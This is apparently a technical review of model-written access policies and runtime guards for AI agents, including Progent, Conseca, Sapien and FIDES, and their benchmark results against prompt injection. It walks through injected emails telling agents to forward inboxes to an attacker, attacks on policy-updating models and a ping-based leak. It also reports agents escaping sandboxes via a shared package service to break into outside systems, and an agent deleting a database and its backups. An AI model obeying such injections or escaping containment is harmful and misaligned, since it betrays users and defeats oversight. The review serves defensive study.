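A model translates each sentence into a small condition. A reviewer, either a person or another model, sees the condition in plain English next to the original sentence and approves or rejects it. Software then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A model drafts the policy only after these limits are set, and it cannot change them. If the draft fails, the solver usually provides a request that the policy wrongly allowed or denied, and the system tells the model whether to tighten or loosen its rules. If the model hasn't succeeded after 20 attempts, the system returns no policy.

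When the researchers removed the embargo rule from the album policy, the solver produced a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The original policy had passed all seven of its checks, but its condition for producers, `principal.isProducer`, is true of anyone who has produced any album. Vatsa and colleagues use this condition to show how a reviewer could later restrict access to the album's own producer. Until a reviewer makes that change, the solver will confirm that producers of other albums can download this one.

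AutoCedar was tested in two main ways. In the first, each of 221 tasks came with floors and ceilings already written, so the test measured only whether a model could satisfy a given property. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved every task, averaging fewer than three attempts and less than five cents per task. The form of the error message made some difference. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 94 with the verifier's ordinary output alone and all 100 with AutoCedar's directions added.

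The other test measured whether AutoCedar captured the meaning of a text. The researchers created 200 structured specifications, and a conventional program turned each into a reference policy. A language model then rewrote each specification as ordinary prose. AutoCedar received the prose and the schema but not the reference policy. Its policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar wrote a correct policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly.

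AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed their own checks, but 19 of them, almost one in ten, were still wrong. In all 19, the mistake was already in the floors or ceilings, so the policy and its checks shared it. In 17, the floor included requests that the reference policy denies, so any policy that passed had to grant too much access. A better solver or more drafts would not have helped, because the policies already did what the limits required.

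The prose in this test was unusually explicit, since a model wrote it from a precise specification. Vatsa and colleagues also used real requirements documents for a medical records system, course registration and conference management. They used another team's annotations of these documents to derive 316 requests with known answers. AutoCedar had to write its own schema, which could not express 46 of the requests. AutoCedar decided 268 of the remaining 270 correctly. Direct generation got 109 of the 316 right.

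### Training a model on the verifier's answers

Zhou and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to write correct policies without a verifier's help while writing them. They built 5,800 scenarios in 44 domains and kept 375 for testing. Handwritten templates supplied the structured rules, GPT-5.5 turned them into prose, and AutoCedar produced the schema, the floors and ceilings, and a policy that satisfied them. The model's policy for a test scenario counts as correct if it is valid and passes all of AutoCedar's checks, even if it differs from AutoCedar's own.

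Each model had one attempt per scenario:

| Model | Valid policies | Correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on examples | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after further training with the verifier | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after both kinds of training | 99.7% | 48.0% |

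Training on 4,386 examples produced most of the improvement, and repeating that training brought no further gain. Rewarding the model for correct policies then had little effect, partly because the smaller model failed all eight attempts on over a third of the tasks. When every attempt gets the same reward, the model has no better attempt to learn from.

The method that worked best, RAISE-OC, uses the verifier's explanations in those cases. It selects up to four of the most common failures and puts each in a separate prompt as a hint, with an example of a wrongly decided request if the solver has one. The model then writes eight new policies. Because the finished model will have to work without hints, training gives more weight to text that the model could also have produced without one. For task $q$, hint $g$ and each piece of text $o_t$, the weight is

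$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, g, o_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the current model's probability of writing $o_t$ without the hint, and the denominator is the model's probability of writing it with the hint at the time it wrote the text. This raised the smaller model's success rate by four percentage points, or 15 scenarios. The researchers ran each training method only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

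The same explanations helped much more when the model received them while writing. After training on examples, the smaller model rose from 42.9% to 64.0% correct when it could see which checks had failed and try again. Telling it only that the policy had failed added about two points.

The low scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 call for some caution. AutoCedar supplied the standard of correctness, and its limits were sometimes wrong in its own test. People and models reviewed only a sample of the scenarios to see whether the text matched the checks. A trained model may also have learned how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous sentences, information the untrained models lacked. In the AutoCedar study, GPT-6-Luna matched an independently produced reference in 66% of cases without any verifier. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the checks in the RAISE study were at fault, but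 the "a third correct" figure depends partly on the reference used for scoring.

An organization can spell out how it interprets its written instructions. Zhou and colleagues created 1,408 scenarios for one fictional company with a fixed schema and six actions. Before training, the smaller model solved 7.8% of the 256 test cases when given only the text and 58.2% when also given the checks. After training on 1,024 examples, it solved 94.9% when given only the text.

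### Helping the author judge

An author who can't read Cedar can still say whether a particular customer should get a refund. For a numerical limit, the useful examples are the limit itself and the values on either side. The faulty AWS rule would handle refunds of $499 and $501 as expected, and only the $500 request would reveal the error.

To find such examples, a team could have two models draft the policy separately, then use a solver to find a request that one draft allows and the other denies. For `amount < 500` and `amount <= 500`, the solver would return $500, and the author could say whether to allow that amount without reading either formula. The method fails when both drafts contain the same mistake, so it works best when different models write the drafts or a person writes one of them. AWS uses customers' examples in a related product that checks chatbots' answers against a formal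 policy. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a way to improve these policies for customers who have written tests in ordinary language.

A plain statement of what a rule does is also easier to check than the rule itself. AgentCore returns each rule with the fragment of text it came from, which makes an omitted sentence easy to spot. It could also state that the policy "allows refunds of up to $499", much as Access Analyzer reports who can use a cloud resource. Software should generate that statement from the rule itself, because a model summarizing its own draft might restate the instructions instead of describing the rule.

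For the most serious risks, a person can write a few required properties before seeing any draft. The finance team in the business-hours example could state once that no payment goes out at night, and a solver could check every later version of the policy against that property. Writing one property is much less work than writing the whole policy, and the property doesn't depend on how the model translated the text.

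### Fluent drafts and hurried developers

The main argument for letting models write the rules is that busy people write them badly. Developers who attach an administrator policy or a bare wildcard grant far more access than almost any plausible model-written draft would. Models can also process long documents without fatigue. Hong's team enforced 23 of 88 rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues report that their pipeline covered more of the same policy automatically. But none of the three studies had developers write policies for the same tasks, so nobody has yet shown that a model's rules are more accurate than a person's.

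The opposite worry is that people will approve any policy that reads well. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey by the software company SonarSource in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before it ships. The survey covered code in general, and the problem may be worse for policies, because a clean compile is little evidence that a policy is correct. In the RAISE tests, nearly every policy from the two large models was valid, but about two-thirds failed a check.

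People seem to judge policies better when they are given a specific request. Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 participants excerpts from two policies and asked which handled a given request better. The participants chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers and direct generation's in eight. This shows that readers can tell two drafts apart when someone has picked the request for them, but not that a reviewer with a single draft and a deadline would think of the right request. The researchers have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers.

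If a team would otherwise use a wildcard, a checked draft is probably an improvement, even if one of its exceptions is wrong. For payments or patient records, the policy's author should decide whether example requests should be allowed and state the most important limits separately. AWS's *start-policy-generation* recommends reviewing generated policies and testing them in log-only mode before production. That test would expose the faulty refund rule as soon as a customer requested exactly $500, because the log would record a denial that somebody could question. But if the midnight rule wrongly allowed a payment, the log would show an ordinary success.

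## Rules made for one task and changed while the agent works

A policy that matches its author's intention exactly may still suit only some of an agent's tasks. A personal assistant needs permission to send email when its user asks it to email Alice an update, but while it summarises unread messages, that permission mainly helps an attacker who has hidden an instruction in one of them. A standing policy that allows sending email doesn't stop the attacker, and one that forbids it blocks the update to Alice. Nobody can write a policy by hand for every possible request, so researchers have tried having a language model write one each time.

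### One policy per request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype from Google. When a user makes a request, a model writes a policy for that task based on the request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy, which stays fixed until the task ends. The model that writes the policy never sees the contents of emails or files, so an instruction hidden there can't change the rules.

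In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email from Alice to work.com addresses if the subject line contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting email. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English so a person can check it. But a rule can be faulty even when its reason is sensible. As printed, the recipient pattern doesn't require the address to end after "work.com", so it would also accept `bob@work.com.example.net`.

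Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the Conseca prototype on 20 file and email tasks, with five runs of each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with one that banned every change. The researchers also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is weak evidence about security, but Conseca blocked forwarding that the deletion-only policy allowed, and the agent completed almost as many tasks.

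If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the permissions the agent needs depend on the email, which the model that writes Conseca's policies isn't allowed to read. That model has to either grant broad access in advance or write a policy that will make the task fail. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider this a fundamental limitation of their design.

### Changing the policy during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that handles such requests by changing an agent's policy as the agent learns more. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as a number below a limit, a value from a list or text that fits a pattern. As in Cedar, forbid rules override allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. After a block, Progent by default returns a message that gives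 the reason and tells the agent to try something else, but a rule can have it stop the agent or ask the user instead.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. After each tool call, a model decides without seeing the result whether the policy might need to change. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

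An attacker may have written part of that result, so Progent checks the proposal before applying it. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. For a proposed policy $P'$, an SMT solver tests whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent compares the permissiveness of the old and new rules, as Zelkova does for cloud policies. If the new rules allow nothing that the old rules blocked, the update is a narrowing and Progent applies it at once. Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

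In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's own account on Slack. One of those recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The policy goes through four versions:

| Policy | What the agent has just learned | What the policy allows | Type of update |
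|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | The user's request | Search for that one email | First policy |
| $P_2$ | The to-do list | Also read the 20 most recent emails, look up Slack details and message anyone on Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| $P_3$ | The user's Slack name, `alice` | The same, but Slack messages can go only to `alice` | Narrowing, applied at once |
| $P_4$ | The recent emails, with the hidden instruction | The same as $P_3$ | No change |

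The agent follows the hidden instruction and tries to email the inbox to Eve. $P_4$ has no rule about sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary. The model that updates the policy might also have followed the hidden instruction and proposed letting the agent email Eve. In that case the solver would have reported an expansion, and the approver could have refused it.

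### What the guarantee covers

Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement. Between one approval and the next, the set of allowed calls can shrink or stay the same but never grow:

$$A(P^{(0)}) \supseteq A(P^{(1)}) \supseteq A(P^{(2)}) \supseteq \dots$$

The property holds however badly an attacker misleads the model, as long as the solver and the enforcement code work correctly. It doesn't cover harm an agent can do with calls it is already allowed to make. $P_4$ allows any text in a Slack message to `alice`, so a hidden instruction could still make the agent put a false claim in the summary. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no extra permissions, and they left two of these out of their tests because the attacks only steer the agent towards a different hotel.

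A narrowing can also be wrong. The step from $P_2$ to $P_3$ relied on the result of a Slack lookup. If an attacker had changed that result to `eve`, the new policy would have allowed the agent to send the summary only to Eve's account. The solver would have accepted this as a narrowing, because $P_2$ already allowed messages to anyone. A more careful approver could have withheld the Slack permission until the agent looked up the name, but then the agent would have needed a second approval. An attacker might also trick the model into removing a permission that the task needs. Progent would apply that change immediately, and the agent would need approval to get the permission back.

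After a mistaken approval, the guarantee uses the larger set of permissions as its new baseline. If the user had agreed to let the agent email Eve, every later policy could have kept that permission without another approval.

### What the main results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of simulated tasks with attacks hidden in the data that agents read. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other scenarios. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many tasks as they did without it. GPT-4o both ran the agents and wrote the policies.

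In these runs, the approver accepted every expansion. The researchers chose this setting to imitate a careless user, but it also meant that Progent applied narrowings and expansions alike, so the solver's result never affected what an agent could do. The headline figures therefore measure how well GPT-4o wrote and updated policies for a program to enforce, not how well the solver check worked.

A comparison of approver settings on AgentDojo gives a better idea of what each part contributes:

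| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion refused | Slightly lower |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text. Refusing expansions could lower the rate by at most one more percentage point, because it was already down to 1.0%. Refusing them can also stop the agent from finishing its task. In the Slack example, the agent would have stayed at $P_1$, where it could find the to-do list but not do anything on it.

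Shi and colleagues got the 0% result by assuming an ideal reviewer, someone with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. The remaining attacks fail almost by definition under that assumption.

They also report that only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. The benchmark may partly explain that low share. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it discovers. Their figure is for tasks rather than updates, but an agent that rarely has to change its plan has few reasons to ask for more access.

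### Tests by other researchers

Several groups have since run Progent themselves. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), whose company builds security tools for agents, used a small open model and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. Li and colleagues wrote AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks.

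| Test | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with Progent | Tasks completed, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6%, 8.2% | 66.7%, 63.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3%, 0.0% | 70.2%, 63.2% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 6.7% |
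| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6%, 1.6% | 51.7%, 25.0% |

Narisetty and colleagues counted completed tasks during attacks, whereas the other figures in the last column come from runs without attacks. Progent still reduces successful attacks on AgentDojo, although the attack success rates are mostly higher than the original 1.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar rate for Progent's released code on the full benchmark, where 24 of 629 attacks succeeded. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attacks succeeded, but people had written Progent's policies by hand.

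These attacks used fixed wording, but a real attacker would adapt to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues tried to fool the model that updates the policy by presenting the harmful action as an authorised part of the task. This succeeded in 2.6% of cases, less often than the ordinary attack, perhaps because the gentler wording was also less likely to change what the agent did. Ma and colleagues had a model rewrite each attack repeatedly, keeping whatever worked. Against Progent, this raised the success rate from 1.5% to 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 8.2% to 7.7%. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, the same method raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28.0%. Rules about actions seem harder to get around than filters for wording. Narisetty and colleagues caution that nobody had yet tried an attack designed to use only calls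 that the policy already allows.

Progent's weakness in these tests was that it hindered the agent's assigned work. In the small-model study, it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On AgentDyn, an agent running GPT-4o completed 6.7% of its tasks with Progent, and Ma and colleagues measured under 7% with two other models. AgentDyn tasks take about seven steps on average and offer 33 tools, compared with three or four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. They also include harmless instructions that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. Li and colleagues found that the policy-writing model misjudged which tools the agent would need, and the errors built up until the policy blocked almost everything useful. The low attack rate on AgentDyn is therefore weak evidence of good protection, since an agent that completes so few of its own tasks can't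 do much for an attacker either.

Choosing the limits once, at the start, worked no better. With GPT-4o, a defence that picks the agent's tools before the task begins completed 8.3% of AgentDyn tasks, and CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program, completed none. The system in *DRIFT* (2025) did best among these systems, at 30.0%. It also makes a plan first, but has a model judge departures from it. Yet on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT reduced task completion by 17.6 percentage points and Progent by only 3.5. Neither DRIFT nor Progent is clearly better for an agent whose tasks vary.

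The standard AgentDojo attack is also now too weak to test many newer models well. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted it in all 20 banking cases without any defence. Adding a strict list of approved payees cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The list had no measurable benefit for those models on this test, though it could help against a stronger attack.

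### When a company's rules meet a task's rules

An organization may want some rules to apply to every task. In Progent, it can write these by hand as a generic policy, which stays fixed while the model changes the task policy. Progent checks the generic policy first, and checks the task policy only if no generic rule matches the call. Shi and colleagues state that the generic policy $G$ and the task policy $P$ together can never allow more than $G$ alone, or $A(G,P) \subseteq A(G)$.

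The algorithm they print doesn't seem to have this property. Suppose the generic policy allows reading the calendar and reading email, and forbids deleting email. The task policy, written by a model, allows reading, sending and deleting email. The last column shows what would happen if both policies had to allow each call:

| Call | Generic policy | Task policy | Progent's algorithm | If both must allow |
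|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Allows | Allows | Allow | Allow |
| Read the calendar | Allows | No rule | Allow | Deny |
| Send email | No rule | Allows | Allow | Deny |
| Delete email | Forbids | Allows | Deny | Deny |

On its own, the generic policy would block sending email, because Progent denies any call that matches no rule. In combination, the call goes through. If $F(G)$ is the set of calls that the generic policy explicitly forbids, the algorithm as written allows

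$$A(G) \cup (A(P) \setminus F(G))$$

So explicit prohibitions hold, and so does monotonic confinement, since shrinking $A(P)$ can't enlarge this set. But a list of permitted tools does not act as an upper limit. The AgentDojo runs depended on this, because their generic policy allowed some read-only tools and forbade nothing. If the stated property had held, no agent could have sent a payment or a message.

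The order of evaluation also matters when the generic policy allows the agent to read all email. A task rule that limits the agent to the 20 most recent messages then has no effect, because Progent never checks that rule.

A permissions boundary in AWS limits a user's own policies by intersection, so a permission that the boundary doesn't mention stays blocked. Under the same rule, an agent could take only the actions allowed by both the administrator's policy $G$ and the model-written policy $P$, or $A(G) \cap A(P)$. Administrators would have the extra work of listing everything that any task might need. But if the company installed a new payment tool, no model-written policy could allow it until a person had added it to the list. With Progent's algorithm, a model-written policy could allow the tool unless an administrator had remembered to forbid it.

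### Asking people to approve

Progent's guarantee depends on the decisions of whoever approves expansions, and people tend to stop reading requests that come too often. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so warnings alone may not help. However, the sample was not representative, and heavy users may see both more incidents and more prompts.

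*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems and finds that flaws in user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Many tools also offer an "always allow" button, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that it silently widens the agent's access. In Progent's terms, each click is an expansion that covers every later call of the same kind.

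Reviewers may also pay less attention as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, and reviewing code is slower than answering a permission prompt. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes that repeatedly approving permissions may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

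Agents often look for another route when a request is refused. When Progent blocks a call, its default message includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments. An approver who rejects one expansion of an agent's permissions may soon get a request for a slightly different one.

The solver could make the approver's job easier. It already separates updates that add access from those that don't. Shi and colleagues also let users set rules for each tool, such as accepting expansions for tools that read trusted local data and asking the user about the rest. A prompt could also show only what the new policy adds. For $P_2$, it would include "send Slack messages to anyone", which might lead the user to ask why the agent needs more than one recipient. The Progent experiments assumed how the approver would behave, so we don't know whether such prompts would help people make better decisions.

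Cloud administrators can also limit the damage from a bad approval by using temporary elevated access. An engineer who can normally only read logs asks for a stronger role to fix a fault, a colleague approves the request, and the role expires after a set time, such as an hour. Progent's rules, however, do not expire. In the Slack example, the agent can keep posting to `alice` after it has delivered the summary, unless the model happens to propose removing the permission.

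An hour would be too long for many agents, though. An agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. A limit on the number of calls would suit agents better. For example, approval to post a summary would cover only one Slack message. Progent's rules apply only to the current call and can't count earlier ones, but AWS's Dogwood can count them within a session.

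## What policy analysis can and cannot say about open-ended behaviour

A gateway that limits an agent to one Slack message does so whether the agent is following its user, making a mistake or obeying a hidden instruction. The same holds for any rule that a solver has analysed. Let $A(P)$ be the tool calls that policy $P$ allows, and $S$ the calls that a company considers acceptable. If a solver proves that

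$$A(P) \subseteq S$$

then every call that passes the gateway is acceptable, whichever model produced it. Nobody has to predict what the agent will do, just as Zelkova can prove that a bucket is private without knowing anything about the programs that use it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, builds on this separation. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. Engineers can trace each decision to a rule and check the rules against a specification. Improvements also accumulate, because removing a permission never brings back a call that the policy already blocked. A proof about the policy still holds when the model is replaced, while the results of attack tests on the old model may not.

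The proof helps only if every call goes through the gateway and the company has defined $S$ correctly. It also covers each call separately, while much of the harm an agent can do depends on several calls together or on what a single call triggers.

### Many small refunds

Suppose a policy allows refunds of less than $500, and a solver has proved that no single call can refund $500 or more. An agent can still issue 200 refunds of $499, for a total of $99,800. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the size of each refund.

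A counter fixes this. Let $s$ be the total paid so far, $a$ the new refund and $C$ the most that the company will pay. The gateway allows the refund only if $a < 500$ and $s + a \le C$. A solver can then check a single step:

$$(s \le C) \land \text{allowed}(s,a) \Rightarrow (s + a \le C)$$

The total starts at zero and no allowed refund can push it above $C$, so it stays within the limit after any number of refunds. This proof by induction still needs no model of the agent.

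The counter adds work. The gateway has to store the total where the agent cannot reset it, which is why the choice of session matters in AWS's Dogwood. It also has to check and update the total as one indivisible step. Suppose the cap is $400 and two requests for $300 refunds arrive at once. If the gateway reads a total of zero for both, it allows both and pays $600. Once legitimate refunds have used up the cap, the next customer can't get a refund until a person steps in.

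Other rules concern order, such as paying an invoice only after someone has approved it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes writing such rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened when. A rule that each payment of amount $x$ on invoice $i$ needs an approval within the previous hour could look like this:

$$\text{pay}_t(i,x) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' \in [t - 1\text{h},\, t]:\ \text{approve}_{t'}(i,x)$$

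Programmers can already write such checks by hand, but separate code for each application is hard to audit or reuse. If a rule is written in a temporal logic instead, an existing monitoring program can enforce it in every application. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) takes a similar approach and counts time in tool calls, so "next" means the agent's next action.

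A monitor can block an agent's call but cannot force the agent to make one. It can enforce "no payment before approval" but not "every refund must be followed by a receipt", because the agent may stop before sending the receipt. *MENTOR* (2026) partly addresses this by setting obligations that the agent must meet before it finishes. When it blocks a call, it also names a step that has to come first or suggests corrected arguments. However, some of its rules depend on the meaning of a tool's text output, which a language model has to label. A wrong label can cause the monitor to enforce a correct rule at the wrong moment.

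### Rules that follow a task

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines order rules with policies that a model writes for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian, who also worked on Sapien, had earlier built Conseca, whose policies could not change during a task. A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls and can refer to what earlier calls returned. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice from a supplier called Acme, the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying, and then lets it pay only Acme and only an amount on that list.

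Sapien also handles the request that Conseca could not, which is to carry out the tasks on a to-do list. The first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list and leaves a gap for the rules on later actions. After the agent fetches the list, a model fills the gap with rules for the tasks on it. If an attacker has edited the list, the new rules will be wrong, but the user did ask the agent to follow the list.

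The researchers tested the policies on the assumption that an attacker fully controls the agent. They asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, and compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task:

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each of four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
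| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon's 108 tasks are longer and draw on more than 600 tools. The attacks in the second row use tools that the user's own task needs, so a list of permitted tools has to include those tools. Sapien blocks twice as many attacks, but about a third still get through.

These figures are evidence on nearly the same question that a solver answers, but they are not proofs. For many of the attacks, another model searched for a way past the policy, and the researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. A solver could not easily have done this, because conditions in a Sapien policy can be arbitrary Python functions. Tiffany and colleagues explain that formal languages meant for advance analysis restrict such conditions to simple comparisons, whereas Sapien only has to evaluate them on actual values. Sapien policies can therefore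 be more exact, but a team cannot in general use a solver to check whether a new policy is stricter than the old one. Cedar's designers made the opposite choice and left out state to keep policies analysable.

Sapien's main drawback is the time it adds. The fixed checks take under a millisecond, but a model needs 148 seconds on average to write the policy for a Toolathlon task. The whole task takes 679 seconds instead of 548. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy takes most of the running time. The agents also completed between one and five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than without a policy, often because the policy was based on a wrong guess about the data. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury".

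### One tool with countless effects

All these rules assume that a tool's name and arguments show what the call will do. That is true of a refund tool, but a tool that runs Python code takes a program as its only argument, and that program could do almost anything.

No checker can reliably work out the effects of every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a file, and it was given one that does a calculation and then deletes a file. The file is deleted only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any calculation ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. A cautious checker could reject every program it cannot analyse, but it would also reject many useful ones.

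Tiffany and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by removing Toolathlon's Python tool for every agent. They kept the terminal but made each policy restrict which commands could run.

A list of commands treated as harmless can still include one that leaks data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that asked for approval before running many network commands, but not before `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up that computer's address, which sends its name across the internet, and the name can carry data. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that an agent may be able to make the same change by clicking a button, typing a command, calling a service directly or running a script, so a rule written for one method does not cover the others.

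Placing the limits where the effects occur is therefore more practical. A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, and it restricts a program without anyone having to understand the code. Programs usually have access to much more than they use. *TClone* (2026) measured what desktop tasks use on an ordinary machine, where programs can make over 400 kinds of request to the operating system and reach more than 100,000 files. People and agents used about a quarter of those kinds of request and a tiny fraction of the files.

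Credentials limit what the program can do to systems outside the sandbox. If the only credential inside allows `s3:GetObject` on one bucket, S3 will reject any attempt to delete or overwrite a file, whatever Python the model writes. Zelkova's existing methods can check these limits by analysing the cloud policy, without having to answer the unanswerable question of what the program will do. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) makes a similar case for data and proposes that databases themselves enforce rules about where their contents may go.

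One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way out of any sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. That service could make outside requests for them, and its shared storage let separate runs exchange messages. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

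The paper attributes the incident to the way OpenAI built the barrier and maintains that containment can work. That seems right for this incident, but it also gives the analyst much more to check. A proof that the sandbox blocked direct connections would have been correct but would have missed the route through the package service. An analyst has to include everything a reachable service can do for the agent, which is a lot when the service is large and general-purpose.

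### Where the data goes

Two calls that are each acceptable can also cause harm together. An agent may need to read the company's salary records and to email a supplier, but it should not email the salaries. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and checking the labels before the data leaves.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how the labels combine. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both:

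$$\{\text{Ann},\text{Bob},\text{Cat}\} \cap \{\text{Bob},\text{Cat},\text{Dan}\} = \{\text{Bob},\text{Cat}\}$$

The gateway lets the agent send the summary only if every recipient is in that set. A second kind of label records whether data came from a trusted source, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. The agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if the decision is based on trusted data.

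Language models make this difficult because any part of the input may influence any part of the output. The safe assumption is that the output carries every label in the input. Once an agent reads one email from a stranger, everything it decides afterwards is treated as untrusted, and it can no longer do much. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion and list it among the field's open problems.

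Three systems from 2025 reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, presents FIDES, which stores untrusted text in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. It can also query a second model about the contents. This second model has no tools and may have to answer in a fixed form.

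Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The second model reads the emails and tells the planner only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and guests into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can get a false meeting added to the calendar but cannot make the planner do anything else.

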